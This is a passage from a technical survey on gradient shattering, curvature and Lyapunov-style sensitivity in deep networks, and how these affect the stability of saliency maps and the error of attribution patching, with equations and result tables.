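Under this rule, an acute angle widens toward 90°. Two inputs just 1° apart reach 18° after about 16 layers. For inputs that start 18° apart, the two rules lead to very different gradient correlations:

| Angle between the inputs | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| shrinks (no normalization) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| stays at 18° | 0.35 | 0.005 |
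| widens (mean subtracted) | 0.10 | $4 \times 10^{-13}$ |

Balduzzi and colleagues measured the same contrast. With batch normalization, about a quarter of the units were on for both of two distinct inputs, as the theorem assumes. Without it, that fraction rose with depth, and by layer 50 of a plain network, units were either always on or always off.

The exponential law therefore does not describe a plain ReLU network without normalization. When $\theta$ is small, it shrinks by about $\theta^2/(3\pi)$ per layer, so after $l$ layers it is roughly $3\pi/l$. Layer $l$ then multiplies the correlation by about $1 - 3/l$, so over $L$ layers the correlation falls like $L^{-3}$. For inputs that start at 90°, the correlation after 50 layers is about 0.0009, which is still very low but far above $10^{-15}$.

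### Order and chaos

Whether two inputs move together or apart is the subject of an older theory of wide random networks. Its central quantity is

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2 \; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z)^2\big],$$

where $\sigma_w^2/N$ is the variance of the weights, $\phi$ is the activation function and $z$ is a typical input to a unit. On average, a layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference between inputs by $\chi$, and backpropagation multiplies the squared length of the gradient by the same factor. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) calls the network ordered if $\chi$ is below 1, so that nearby inputs converge, and chaotic if it is above 1, so that they separate. Once the activations have settled at a constant size, the Lyapunov exponent is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\chi$, as *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition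 in deep networks* (2026) confirms.

The link to shattering comes from the neural tangent kernel,

$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial F(x')}{\partial \theta_p},$$

which sums over all the network's weights and biases $\theta_p$. It measures the overlap between the gradients at two inputs, but these are gradients with respect to the parameters, whereas attributions use gradients with respect to features or activations. The two are closely related, because the gradient for a weight is the activation below it times the backward signal above it.

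Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019), in *Order and Chaos*, divided the kernel by its values at $x$ and at $x'$, which turns it into a correlation. For smooth activation functions, they proved that this correlation tends to 1 with depth in the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase it tends exponentially to 0, unless the two inputs are identical or exactly opposite. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, explained why the correlation tends to 0 in the chaotic phase. The overlap between gradients at different inputs stays finite, while the overlap of a gradient with itself grows like $\chi^L$.

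This affects learning because a small training step on one example changes the output for another in proportion to the kernel between them. If the kernel is almost zero, the network can memorize each example without learning anything about the others. Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network classified all its training images correctly, but accuracy on new images was around 10%, no better than guessing. They compare these networks to hash functions, which send similar inputs to unrelated outputs.

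Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, find that the angle between inputs changes polynomially with depth, rather than exponentially, when $\chi$ is exactly 1. They also find that the neural tangent kernel of residual networks approaches its limit polynomially for any initial weight variance. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, had already found that angles change similarly slowly in random residual networks with tanh. They describe these networks as staying near the boundary between order and chaos for many layers.

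### Shattering and the size of the gradient

Balduzzi and colleagues describe shattering as a separate problem from exploding or vanishing gradients. Their theorem for plain networks supports this, since the correlation between the gradients at two inputs halves at every layer while the variance stays at 1. But the theorem requires that the variance be constant and that a quarter of the units be on for both inputs, and a wide plain ReLU network does not meet both conditions at once. Without normalization, the variance is constant but more than a quarter of the units are on for both inputs. Batch normalization brings that fraction to about a quarter but makes the variance grow.

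Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, proved that this growth occurs in plain random networks for every common activation function. With ReLU and large batches, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi - 1} \approx 1.467$$

per layer. Over 50 layers the gradient becomes about 14,000 times as long. In their experiments on MNIST, plain networks with batch normalization were untrainable beyond about 50 layers, whatever the batch size.

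In Fei and colleagues' network with centered weights, removing the mean shrinks the activations, so the weight variance has to rise from $2/N$ to about $2.93/N$ to keep them at a constant size. Multiplying by the half of the units that are on for one input gives 1.467 for the gradient variance. Multiplying by the quarter that are on for two unrelated inputs gives 0.733 for the covariance. The ratio is still exactly one half, so the theorem's conclusion about correlation still holds after normalization, but the gradient size is no longer constant.

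The Lyapunov exponent would serve as a warning in these plain networks. It is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 1.467 \approx 0.19$ per layer, which is positive, so the networks are chaotic. The separation of inputs that increases the gradient's norm also makes the gradient change from one input to the next.

Whether normalization has this effect can depend on where it is applied. Jacot and colleagues showed that layer normalization makes a wide plain network chaotic if it comes after the activation function and the biases are small, but makes no difference if it comes before. ReLU outputs have a positive mean that normalization can remove, whereas the inputs to the activation function in a wide layer already average close to zero.

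A positive exponent does not by itself imply shattering, however. In a ReLU network without biases or normalization, doubling every weight doubles the gradient once per layer at every input. All the units switch at the same places as before, so every gradient correlation stays the same, although the exponent rises by $\log 2$. Seleznova and Kutyniok proved a related result for the tangent kernel. In very deep and wide networks of this kind, the expected kernel between two different inputs is at least a quarter of its value for a single input, for any weight scale. (The kernel includes the upper layers, whose gradients have passed through few others and are still similar, so the gradients at the input can be far less correlated than this bound suggests.)

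To detect shattering in random ReLU networks, one should therefore subtract the growth of the activations from the exponent, as Farid did for single layers of Pythia. The corrected exponent is zero for the plain network without normalization, where the correlation falls like $L^{-3}$. With batch normalization, the corrected exponent is 0.19 and the correlation falls exponentially.

Even the corrected exponent can fail to reflect a slower loss of correlation. In the 100-layer residual network with batch normalization and $\beta = 1$, the squared gradient grows 100-fold, a rate of only about 0.02 per layer, yet the correlation between unrelated inputs falls to 0.11.

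### After training

These theorems all assume random weights. Training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data, so the products along different paths become correlated. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training but did not prove it, and they leave the effect of shattering on training as an open problem.

Seleznova and Kutyniok's experiments show that gradients can become more organized during training. They trained 20-layer ReLU networks on MNIST and computed the tangent kernel for 100 images, ten of each digit. Before training, the kernel was largest between each image and itself, and its other values did not depend on the digit. After training, it had blocks of larger values for images of the same digit, so the gradients overlapped more within a class than between classes. These were gradients with respect to the weights, in fairly small networks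 without batch normalization, so they offer only indirect evidence about heat maps.

Batch-normalized networks also change quickly in training, but the change is in the size of their gradients. Yang and colleagues found that after a single training step the gradients no longer grew exponentially toward the input. In VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, the gradients of all layers were about equally large relative to their weights after ten epochs. This happens mainly because the first update makes the weights of the early layers very large. Batch normalization cancels any rescaling of the weights before it, so larger weights leave the outputs the same but shrink the gradient with respect to those weights. The rescaling also leaves the gradient with respect to the input unchanged, so balanced weight gradients are not evidence that an input attribution has become steadier.

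Some trained networks have unsteady gradients. VGG-16's gradient changes rapidly between frames of the weightlifter video, as one would expect from shattering. However, real frames differ in many ways at once, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Lee compared gradients in Gemma-4, a transformer, under different number formats, which in effect compares them at two neighbouring states of a trained residual network. The gradients were almost unrelated in the lowest layers but agreed closely in the upper half, where the backward signal had passed through fewer layers. This pattern fits shattering, but the gradients came from a training loss on medical prompts, and they may behave differently for the score of a single token or for ordinary text.

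Papers on attribution sometimes use the term more loosely. *GLIMPSE* (2025) presents a method for explaining vision-language models. It links noisy, speckled heat maps to gradient shattering, but describes shattering as strong fluctuation of the gradient across layers. Balduzzi and colleagues used the term for fluctuation across inputs, and either kind can occur without the other. In the scalar network with $a = -3$ and $h = 1$, for example, the gradient changed sign at every layer but was the same for every input.

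A user can check a trained model for shattering by running two backward passes, one at the original input and one at a slightly changed copy, and computing the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The result depends on the size of the change. In a ReLU network, a change too small to switch any unit leaves the gradient unchanged, so the cosine is 1 even if the gradient is badly shattered at a larger scale. The test is therefore most informative with changes that the user would expect not to affect the explanation, such as slight camera noise or the difference between two video frames.

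## Whether sensitivity predicts how much attributions vary

A Lyapunov exponent limits the size of the gradient, while gradient correlation depends on how far the gradient changes between inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a formal reason to care about the change. If all we know about a model is that its gradients are bounded, then in the paper's sense the gradient at one input is not informative about the function around it. It becomes informative if we also know that

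$$\|\nabla F(x) - \nabla F(y)\| \le \delta\,\|x - y\|$$

for all $x$ and $y$ in a small ball around that input. A low exponent gives only a bound on the gradient. To bound its rate of change, one has to differentiate again.

### The second derivative of a deep network

In a chain of layers that each hold a single number, the gradient is the product of the layers' slopes $f_i'$. Differentiating a product means differentiating one factor at a time and adding the results. The slope of layer $i$ depends on the number that reaches it, and that number changes with the input at the rate $f_1' \cdots f_{i-1}'$. Therefore

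$$F'' = \sum_{i=1}^{L} f_i''\,\Big(\prod_{j<i} f_j'\Big)^2 \prod_{k>i} f_k' .$$

Each term contains the curvature of one layer $i$, the backward growth after it, and the square of the forward growth before it. The forward growth is squared because the layers before $i$ carry the disturbance up to it and then carry the altered gradient back to the input.

Wider layers follow the same pattern. Let $P_i = J_{i-1} \cdots J_1$ be the forward product up to layer $i$, and let $g_i$ be the backward signal that arrives at the layer's output. The Hessian of the score is

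$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{L} P_i^\top \Big(\sum_k g_{i,k}\, D^2 f_{i,k}\Big) P_i ,$$

where $D^2 f_{i,k}$ holds the second derivatives of the layer's $k$-th output. A linear layer has no curvature, and neither does the skip connection of a residual layer.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this structure into a guarantee. If $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of a function and $L_{Df}$ that of its Jacobian, then for $h = f \circ g$

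$$L_{Dh} \le L_{Dg}\,L_f + L_{Df}\,L_g^2 .$$

Applying this layer by layer gives a bound for a whole network, including a residual one. The bound is the same for all inputs, so it can't be used to compare them. A version anchored at a given input is tighter but still uses some global constants.

For a heat map, the relative change in the gradient matters more than the absolute change. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the norm of the Hessian by the norm of the gradient and call the result normalized curvature. In the scalar chain, the division removes the backward growth and one copy of the forward growth:

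$$\left|\frac{F''}{F'}\right| \le \sum_{i=1}^{L} \left|\frac{f_i''}{f_i'}\right| \prod_{j<i} |f_j'| .$$

(Their printed formula also multiplies each term by the slope of layer $i$ itself, which appears to be a slip.)

Now suppose that every layer has normalized curvature $\kappa$ and multiplies a small change by $e^r$. The sum becomes

$$\kappa\left(1 + e^{r} + \cdots + e^{(L-1)r}\right) = \kappa\,\frac{e^{rL} - 1}{e^r - 1} .$$

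For positive $r$ it grows like $e^{rL}$, for $r = 0$ it equals $\kappa L$, and for negative $r$ it never exceeds $\kappa/(1 - e^r)$.

| Growth rate per layer | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| $r = -0.1$ | $10.4\,\kappa$ | $10.5\,\kappa$ |
| $r = 0$ | $50\,\kappa$ | $100\,\kappa$ |
| $r = 0.1$ | $1{,}402\,\kappa$ | about $209{,}000\,\kappa$ |

With $r = 0.1$ and 50 layers, a disturbance grows by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, and the bound on the gradient's relative change is 28 times as large as it would be without growth. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, the bound permits a 10% change in the gradient once the input has moved by 0.0007, compared with 0.02 without growth. Gradients in wide random networks with smooth activation functions show the same contrast, decorrelating exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase and staying correlated in the ordered phase.

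Shortening the residual step by scaling every branch by $1/L$ divides each layer's curvature in the sum by roughly $L$ and reduces its growth rate to $a/L$ for some constant $a$. The bound then approaches $\kappa(e^a - 1)/a$ as the network gets deeper. This is a reason to expect steadier gradients from short steps even when the weights are not random, provided that training does not enlarge the branches to compensate.

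### What the argument assumes

The exponent predicts the bound only if $\kappa$ is about the same everywhere, which the exponent does not guarantee. The earlier examples $\tanh(50x)$ and $0.05\sin(1000x)$ have equal exponents at $x = 0$ but very different curvature nearby. A linear network has $\kappa = 0$ whatever its exponent.

The sum also depends on how much a disturbance has grown by each intermediate layer, while the exponent of the whole network measures only the total growth. In the language models that Jaca and colleagues examined, disturbances grew in the first few layers and shrank in the last ones. Such a network could have a small exponent even if disturbances become large in its middle layers.

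Dividing by the gradient is less safe when a layer has many units, because their contributions can cancel. Suppose one layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x,\; x^2 - x)$ and the next adds the two numbers. The output is $x^2$, whose gradient at zero is 0 and whose second derivative is 2, so the gradient's relative change is unbounded there. Srinivas and colleagues extend their bound to wide layers, but the simplified form in their main text does not account for this cancellation.

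Finally, the result is an upper limit on a first-order estimate. The actual change may be smaller because the terms may cancel and a typical disturbance may not point in the most sensitive direction. For larger input changes, of length $\|\epsilon\|$, Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient's relative change is at most $\|\epsilon\|\,C\exp(\|\epsilon\|\,C)$, where $C$ is the largest normalized curvature at any input.

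ReLU networks need a different calculation, because their slopes are constant except at the switches. When the input crosses the switch of a unit with incoming value $z_k$, the gradient jumps by

$$\pm\, g_k \nabla z_k ,$$

where $g_k$ is the backward signal at the unit. In the small worked network, turning on $z_1$ adds $2 \times (1, -1)$ to the gradient, which takes it from $(1, 1)$ to $(3, -1)$. The forward growth still counts twice. A larger $\nabla z_k$ makes the jump bigger, and it also makes $z_k$ move faster, so the same change of input crosses more switches. The density of units with $z_k$ near zero takes the place of curvature. Jumps in unrelated directions partly cancel, so the total can grow more slowly than the number of switches.

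Another option is to replace ReLU with softplus,

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows and has a normalized curvature of at most $\beta$. Srinivas and colleagues imitated ReLU with $\beta = 1{,}000$. The bound then allows a curvature of 1,000 from a single activation function before any amplification, but the average they measured for an entire 18-layer residual classifier was 271. The formula is better at showing which quantities matter than at predicting a number.

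### Training smoother models

Srinivas and colleagues used the formula to design a training method. They made $\beta$ trainable and penalized large values, rescaled the weight matrices so that none could stretch a vector, and limited how much batch normalization could amplify its input. They then compared 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows derivatives of the loss, averaged over test images. The gradient penalty discourages large input gradients, and adversarial training trains on images altered within a small range to raise the loss.

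| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 | 77.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89.5 | 77.2% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25.3 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 63.8 | 77.0% |

The low-curvature network has slightly larger gradients than the standard one but only a quarter of its normalized curvature. An exponent that extended to the loss would therefore rank the two networks in the wrong order. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to the images, the relative change in gradients was about a tenth as large for low-curvature models as for the standard model. The change also quite closely followed the predicted trend of curvature times the size of the noise. This is strong evidence that curvature explains differences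 between models in how much their gradients change.

They also found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while normalized curvature differed by 2% to 15%, depending on the model. A warning threshold based on gradient size may therefore be unreliable on new images if it was calibrated on training data.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) extends the comparison to transformers. It links a smaller input Hessian to steadier attributions and tests ways to reduce the Hessian on a residual network and a vision transformer. The robustness scores of different attribution methods were highly correlated, which suggests that much of the instability comes from the model rather than the choice of method.

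A user who looks only at the top few features needs their order to be stable, and that depends on the gaps between their scores as well as on curvature. A change of 0.1 can reorder scores of 1.00 and 0.99 but not scores of 3 and 1. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains models to widen these gaps rather than to reduce curvature. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) describes CIFAR-10 models that were equally robust in their classifications but not in their explanations. It attributes explanation robustness mainly to a high initial value of the explanation loss and only slightly to a flatter loss landscape. Resistance to an attack on the explanation is therefore imperfect evidence of low curvature.

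Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the activations after an early block of the network. Their motivating bound covers a model with one layer, $F(x) = \phi(w \cdot x)$:

$$\|\nabla F(x') - \nabla F(x)\| \le \sup|\phi''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\| .$$

The weight norm is squared for the same reason that forward growth is squared in the deep case.

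They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with blurring on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three models classified correctly. Under random noise that left the prediction unchanged, heat maps changed less after adversarial training, and less still with blurring. But a second measure, relative output stability, got worse with adversarial training. For plain gradients on CIFAR-10, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55 (lower is better), and adding blurring reduced it only to 2.54.

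Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between two kinds of stability, but a simpler explanation may be how the measure is defined. It divides the relative change in the attribution by the change in the model's outputs, and adversarial training is designed to make outputs change less. If the attribution changed half as much as before and the outputs a third as much, the measure would get 50% worse even though both had become more stable.

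In their test of faithfulness, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and tracks the model's performance, blurring left the scores about the same or higher in most cases. But accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with blurring. Smoother training produced a different, less accurate classifier, so the steadier heat maps explain that classifier's predictions rather than the original's.

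Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate heat maps from 1 to 5. Average trust in the model's classification rose from 2.02 for ordinary training to 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. When the students compared the three maps side by side, 58% preferred the one from the model with blurring. These ratings measure how convincing the maps look, and people can find an incorrect map convincing.

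### Noise in the residual layers

Jha, Ewetz and colleagues (2021), in *On Smoother Attributions using Neural Stochastic Differential Equations*, approached the problem from the theory of differential equations. They trained three residual image classifiers with random noise added in every block,

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f(x_l) + \text{noise},$$

and compared them with the same architectures trained without noise. They call the noisy networks neural stochastic differential equations and the others neural ODEs, but both are ordinary residual networks with no solver. They switched the noise off before computing attributions.

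Their main measure was sensitivity, the largest relative change in an attribution when the input moves within a small range. They averaged it over 100 ImageNet photographs and repeated the analysis five times. Training with noise lowered the sensitivity of all four attribution methods on all three networks. On ResNet-50, the sensitivity of integrated gradients fell from 0.579 to 0.450. The sensitivity of plain gradients fell less, by 7% to 10% depending on the network. On ResNet-50 it was still 0.551 after training with noise, so a small disturbance to the input could change the gradient by more than half its length.

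The claim that the new attributions are also sharper rests on a handful of example pictures, such as one where a hummingbird stands out more clearly from a tree. Jha and colleagues report that more noise made the pictures look better but lowered the network's accuracy. They also report that they did not measure how the amount of noise affected sensitivity.

*Shaping Noise for Robust Attributions in Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (Jha, Ewetz and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 1,000 photographs, concentrated the noise on features that had received high attributions in the previous round of training. On ResNet-50, the sensitivity of plain gradients was 0.596 without noise, 0.551 with uniform noise and 0.478 with shaped noise. Despite the lower sensitivity, the paper presents the plain gradient map as a failure case, because in its example the map looked no sharper than the ordinary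 network's.

The follow-up also tested faithfulness by restoring regions of a blurred photograph, starting with those with the highest attributions, and tracking the model's confidence. The score for integrated gradients rose from 0.544 for the ordinary network to 0.652 with uniform noise and 0.683 with shaped noise. The gradients between the black baseline and the photograph may partly explain the increase. In both the ordinary network and the one with shaped noise, the class score reached 95% of its final value about a tenth of the way along. After that point, the gradients stayed large in the ordinary network and kept contributing to the attribution, while those in the network with shaped noise became very small.

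The theory behind these results is weaker than the measurements. The theorem in the first paper concerns the sum of the attributions. For integrated gradients, this sum equals the change in output from the baseline, so the theorem is about the stability of the output. Individual attributions can change substantially while their sum stays the same, for example from $(6, -1)$ to $(2, 3)$. The proof also compares upper bounds on the two networks' responses instead of the responses themselves.

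An earlier analysis does connect noise with Lyapunov exponents. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural SDE*, consider two runs of a network that start from slightly different inputs and receive identical noise. If the noise is proportional to the state, with strength $\sigma$, the difference $\epsilon$ between the runs satisfies

$$d\epsilon = \big[f(x + \epsilon) - f(x)\big]\,dt + \sigma\,\epsilon\,dB ,$$

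where $B$ is Brownian motion. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, the long-run exponent is at most $K - \sigma^2/2$. The difference therefore almost surely shrinks when $\sigma^2 > 2K$.

This result does not explain the steadier attributions. Noise that does not depend on the state is the same in both runs and drops out of the equation for $\epsilon$. The noise was also switched off when the attributions were computed, so it could not have stabilized them then. The steadiness must come from the trained weights.

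Averaging over the noise can undo its stabilizing effect. For $dx = x\,dt + \sigma x\,dB$, strong noise makes almost every run shrink toward zero, but the average over runs grows like $e^t$ for any $\sigma$, because a few rare runs become extremely large. The averaged output is then as sensitive to the input as it would be without noise. Liu and colleagues did find that noise slowed the growth of an adversarial disturbance through a trained network and improved accuracy and robustness, but they did not examine attributions.

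### Ranking individual attributions

A user with a single trained model needs to know which of its attributions to trust. The comparisons above do not show this. Even if curvature explains why one network's attributions are steadier than another's, a stability measure may still fail to rank either network's inputs by how much their attributions vary.

Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, tested such a ranking. The attribution condition number is

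$$\kappa_{\text{attr}}(x) = \frac{\sigma_1(x)}{\mathrm{median}_k\,\sigma_k(x)},$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the Jacobian from the input to the class scores. A large value means that the network stretches one direction far more than is typical. For each test image, Katende added small random disturbances and measured the average change in the gradient of the predicted class. On MNIST, the correlations between this change, the condition number and a related measure of the spread of the singular values were weak and varied with the random seed. They were weak on CIFAR images too.

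The result is less decisive than it sounds because the spread measure clustered around 3.3 on MNIST, and noise or other influences can easily hide a relationship over such a narrow range. Still, there was little reason to expect a relationship, because the condition number contains only first derivatives.

Katende also trained models with a penalty on extreme singular values. Disturbances then shifted the distribution of attributions much less, but the condition number barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the measure of this shift fell from 220 to 51, while the condition number fell from 1.18 to 1.12. On CIFAR-100, the shift fell from 47 to 14 and the condition number from 1.27 to 1.26. Smaller gradients may explain part of the improvement, but the reported diagnostics do not include gradient size.

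Katende also proposes a stability index that combines several derivatives of the model and is meant to bound how fast attributions change. The index includes the Hessian with respect to the weights, but the change in an attribution depends on the Hessian with respect to the input. The proof reuses the argument for bounding changes in the output, so it does not establish a bound for attributions.

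No published study appears to measure finite-time Lyapunov exponents and attribution stability on the same inputs. Storm and colleagues point out that some inputs can have large positive exponents even when the average over all inputs is zero, so an average for the model would be a poor substitute for measuring the exponents of each input.

The closest evidence comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), which compared an adversarially trained classifier with one trained to have small gradients. In the second model, gradient and Hessian norms varied more from image to image, but their ratio varied less. The paper infers that both norms are large on the same images. If so, a large gradient predicts a large absolute change in the gradient but does little to predict the relative change, which is what a rescaled heat map shows. A test of exponents would need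 to distinguish absolute from relative change.

Exponents might even rank inputs backward near a decision boundary. For $F(x) = \tanh(50x)$, the slope is largest at the boundary, $x = 0$, so the exponent peaks there. The normalized curvature, $100\,|\tanh(50x)|$, is zero at the boundary and rises on either side. The gradient at the input with the highest exponent therefore changes least, in relative terms, under a very small disturbance.

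An exponent would also have to be useful enough to justify the computation it requires. Jaca and colleagues used 50 rounds of power iteration, which takes 50 forward and 50 backward products for each input. Two backward passes, one at the input and one at a slightly noisy copy, measure the change in the gradient directly.

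## The error of using a gradient for a finite change

If a gradient changes on the way from one point to another, it will mispredict the difference in output between them. Activation patching moves a component's activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, and its measured effect adds up the small changes along that line:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt .$$

Attribution patching uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole distance, like a single Euler step. Its error is therefore

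$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \int_0^1 \big[\nabla M(a + t\delta) - \nabla M(a)\big] \cdot \delta \; dt .$$

If the gradient changes at a constant rate, the bracket equals $tH\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian at $a$, and the integral is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. Otherwise there is also a remainder. To bound it, Zhang and Wang assume that the Hessian changes by at most $L_3\, t\|\delta\|$ by the time the activation has moved a fraction $t$ of the way. The remainder is then at most

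$$\int_0^1 (1 - t)\, L_3\, t\, \|\delta\|^3 \, dt = \frac{L_3 \|\delta\|^3}{6} .$$

Halving the patch halves the first-order estimate, quarters the Hessian term and divides the bound on the remainder by eight. The Hessian term usually makes up most of the error for small patches, but the remainder can exceed the Hessian term for large ones.

The assumption suits the smooth activation functions of most language models but fails where a ReLU switches on or off. Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from the Hessian at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of the combinations of attention head and prompt in GPT-2 and for 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Some violations are likely because three points can miss where the Hessian changes fastest.

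The function $M(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$ levels off as $a$ grows. At $a = 0$, its slope is 1 and its second derivative is $-1$. For a patch that raises $a$ from 0 to 1, the gradient predicts a rise of 1, the Hessian term is $-0.5$, and the true rise is 0.632. For a patch that raises $a$ from 0 to 4, the gradient predicts a rise of 4 and the Hessian term is $-8$, but the true rise is only 0.982.

### The reliability score

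Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides the size of the Hessian term by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|} .$$

If the remainder is negligible, the score equals the error as a fraction of the estimate, so a score of 1 means that the error is as large as the estimate. In the example, the patch of 1 has a score of 0.5 and the patch of 4 has a score of 2. The actual errors are 37% and 75% of the estimate, so the score is higher for the less reliable estimate but overstates both errors.

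The estimate can also be far too low. A GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words had a measured effect of 0.765 but an estimated effect of only 0.174. The error was 3.4 times the estimate, but the score was 1.32. This can happen when the gradient is small at the start of the patch and grows along the way, as with a saturated unit. In the example, moving $a$ from 4 back to 0 gives an estimate of $-0.07$ and a score of 2, but the true change is $-0.98$, so the error is more than 12 times the estimate.

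Zhang and Wang tested the score as a warning by comparing it with actual errors for 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The rank correlation was 0.48. The AUC was 0.70, meaning that an estimate off by more than half had a 70% chance of scoring higher than an acceptable one. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the bad estimates (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (the precision).

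These percentages imply that about 16% of the estimates were bad. Out of 1,000 components, the threshold would flag 400, of which 144 are bad and 256 acceptable. Only about 18 of the 600 it does not flag are bad. It is therefore reasonable to rely on estimates with low scores and check the components with high scores.

The same figures show that the score works better with a cutoff than as a ranking. Classifying components only by whether they scored above or below 0.3 would give an AUC of about 0.79. The reported AUC is lower, so among flagged components, higher scores must have belonged more often to acceptable estimates than to bad ones.

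Zhang and Wang also sorted the components of several models into quarters, once by patch size and once by measured effect. In the upper three quarters, the AUC was above 0.97 for every model and both ways of sorting. The much weaker overall result must therefore come from the smallest quarter and from comparisons between quarters. For a tiny effect, relative error is a ratio of two numbers close to zero, so it can be large even when the error itself is too small to matter. A user can exclude the smallest patches in advance, because both activations are already known, but excluding the smallest effects would require the measurements that the score is meant to avoid.

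The threshold does not carry over reliably from one sample to another. In a separate analysis of Pythia-410M, the same threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components.

### Correcting the estimate

The Hessian with respect to an activation with 1,000 numbers has a million entries, but the correction requires only the product $H\delta$, which can be computed with two backward passes. The first computes the gradient and records the operations used. The second differentiates the single number $\nabla M \cdot \delta$, which gives $H\delta$. Taking the dot product with $\delta$ and halving gives the missing term. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

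Zhang and Wang build the correction into a procedure:

1. Screen all components with attribution patching.
2. Flag those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Fix the flagged estimates by adding the Hessian term.

The second step already requires the Hessian term for every component, so one can correct every estimate without further computation. Zhang and Wang report that on GPT-2 the selective procedure achieved 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation, but this is possible only if the 28% excludes scoring the other components. Flagging is more useful for choosing which components to check with a more computationally intensive method, such as an actual patch or a correction in several steps.

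Several steps are necessary when the patch is large. In the example with a patch of 4, adding the Hessian term changes the estimate from 4 to $-4$, which is further from the truth and has the wrong sign. The multi-step method divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and recomputes the gradient and Hessian term at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta .$$

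Each part leaves a remainder of at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(6K^3)$. There are $K$ parts, so the total error is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$, and doubling $K$ should divide the error by about four.

| Estimate of $M(\delta) - M(0)$ | $\delta = 1$ | $\delta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.000 | 4.000 |
| One correction | 0.500 | $-4.000$ |
| Four steps | 0.625 | 0.777 |
| Eight steps | 0.630 | 0.936 |
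| True change | 0.632 | 0.982 |

The experiments covered five model families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, as in the example of John, Mary and the bag; giving a year later than one in the prompt ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17"); and factual completion. The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. Integrated gradients here averages the gradient at 10 points along the patch of a single head.

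| Task and model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Names, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Years, GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Years, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
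| Years, Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Years, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
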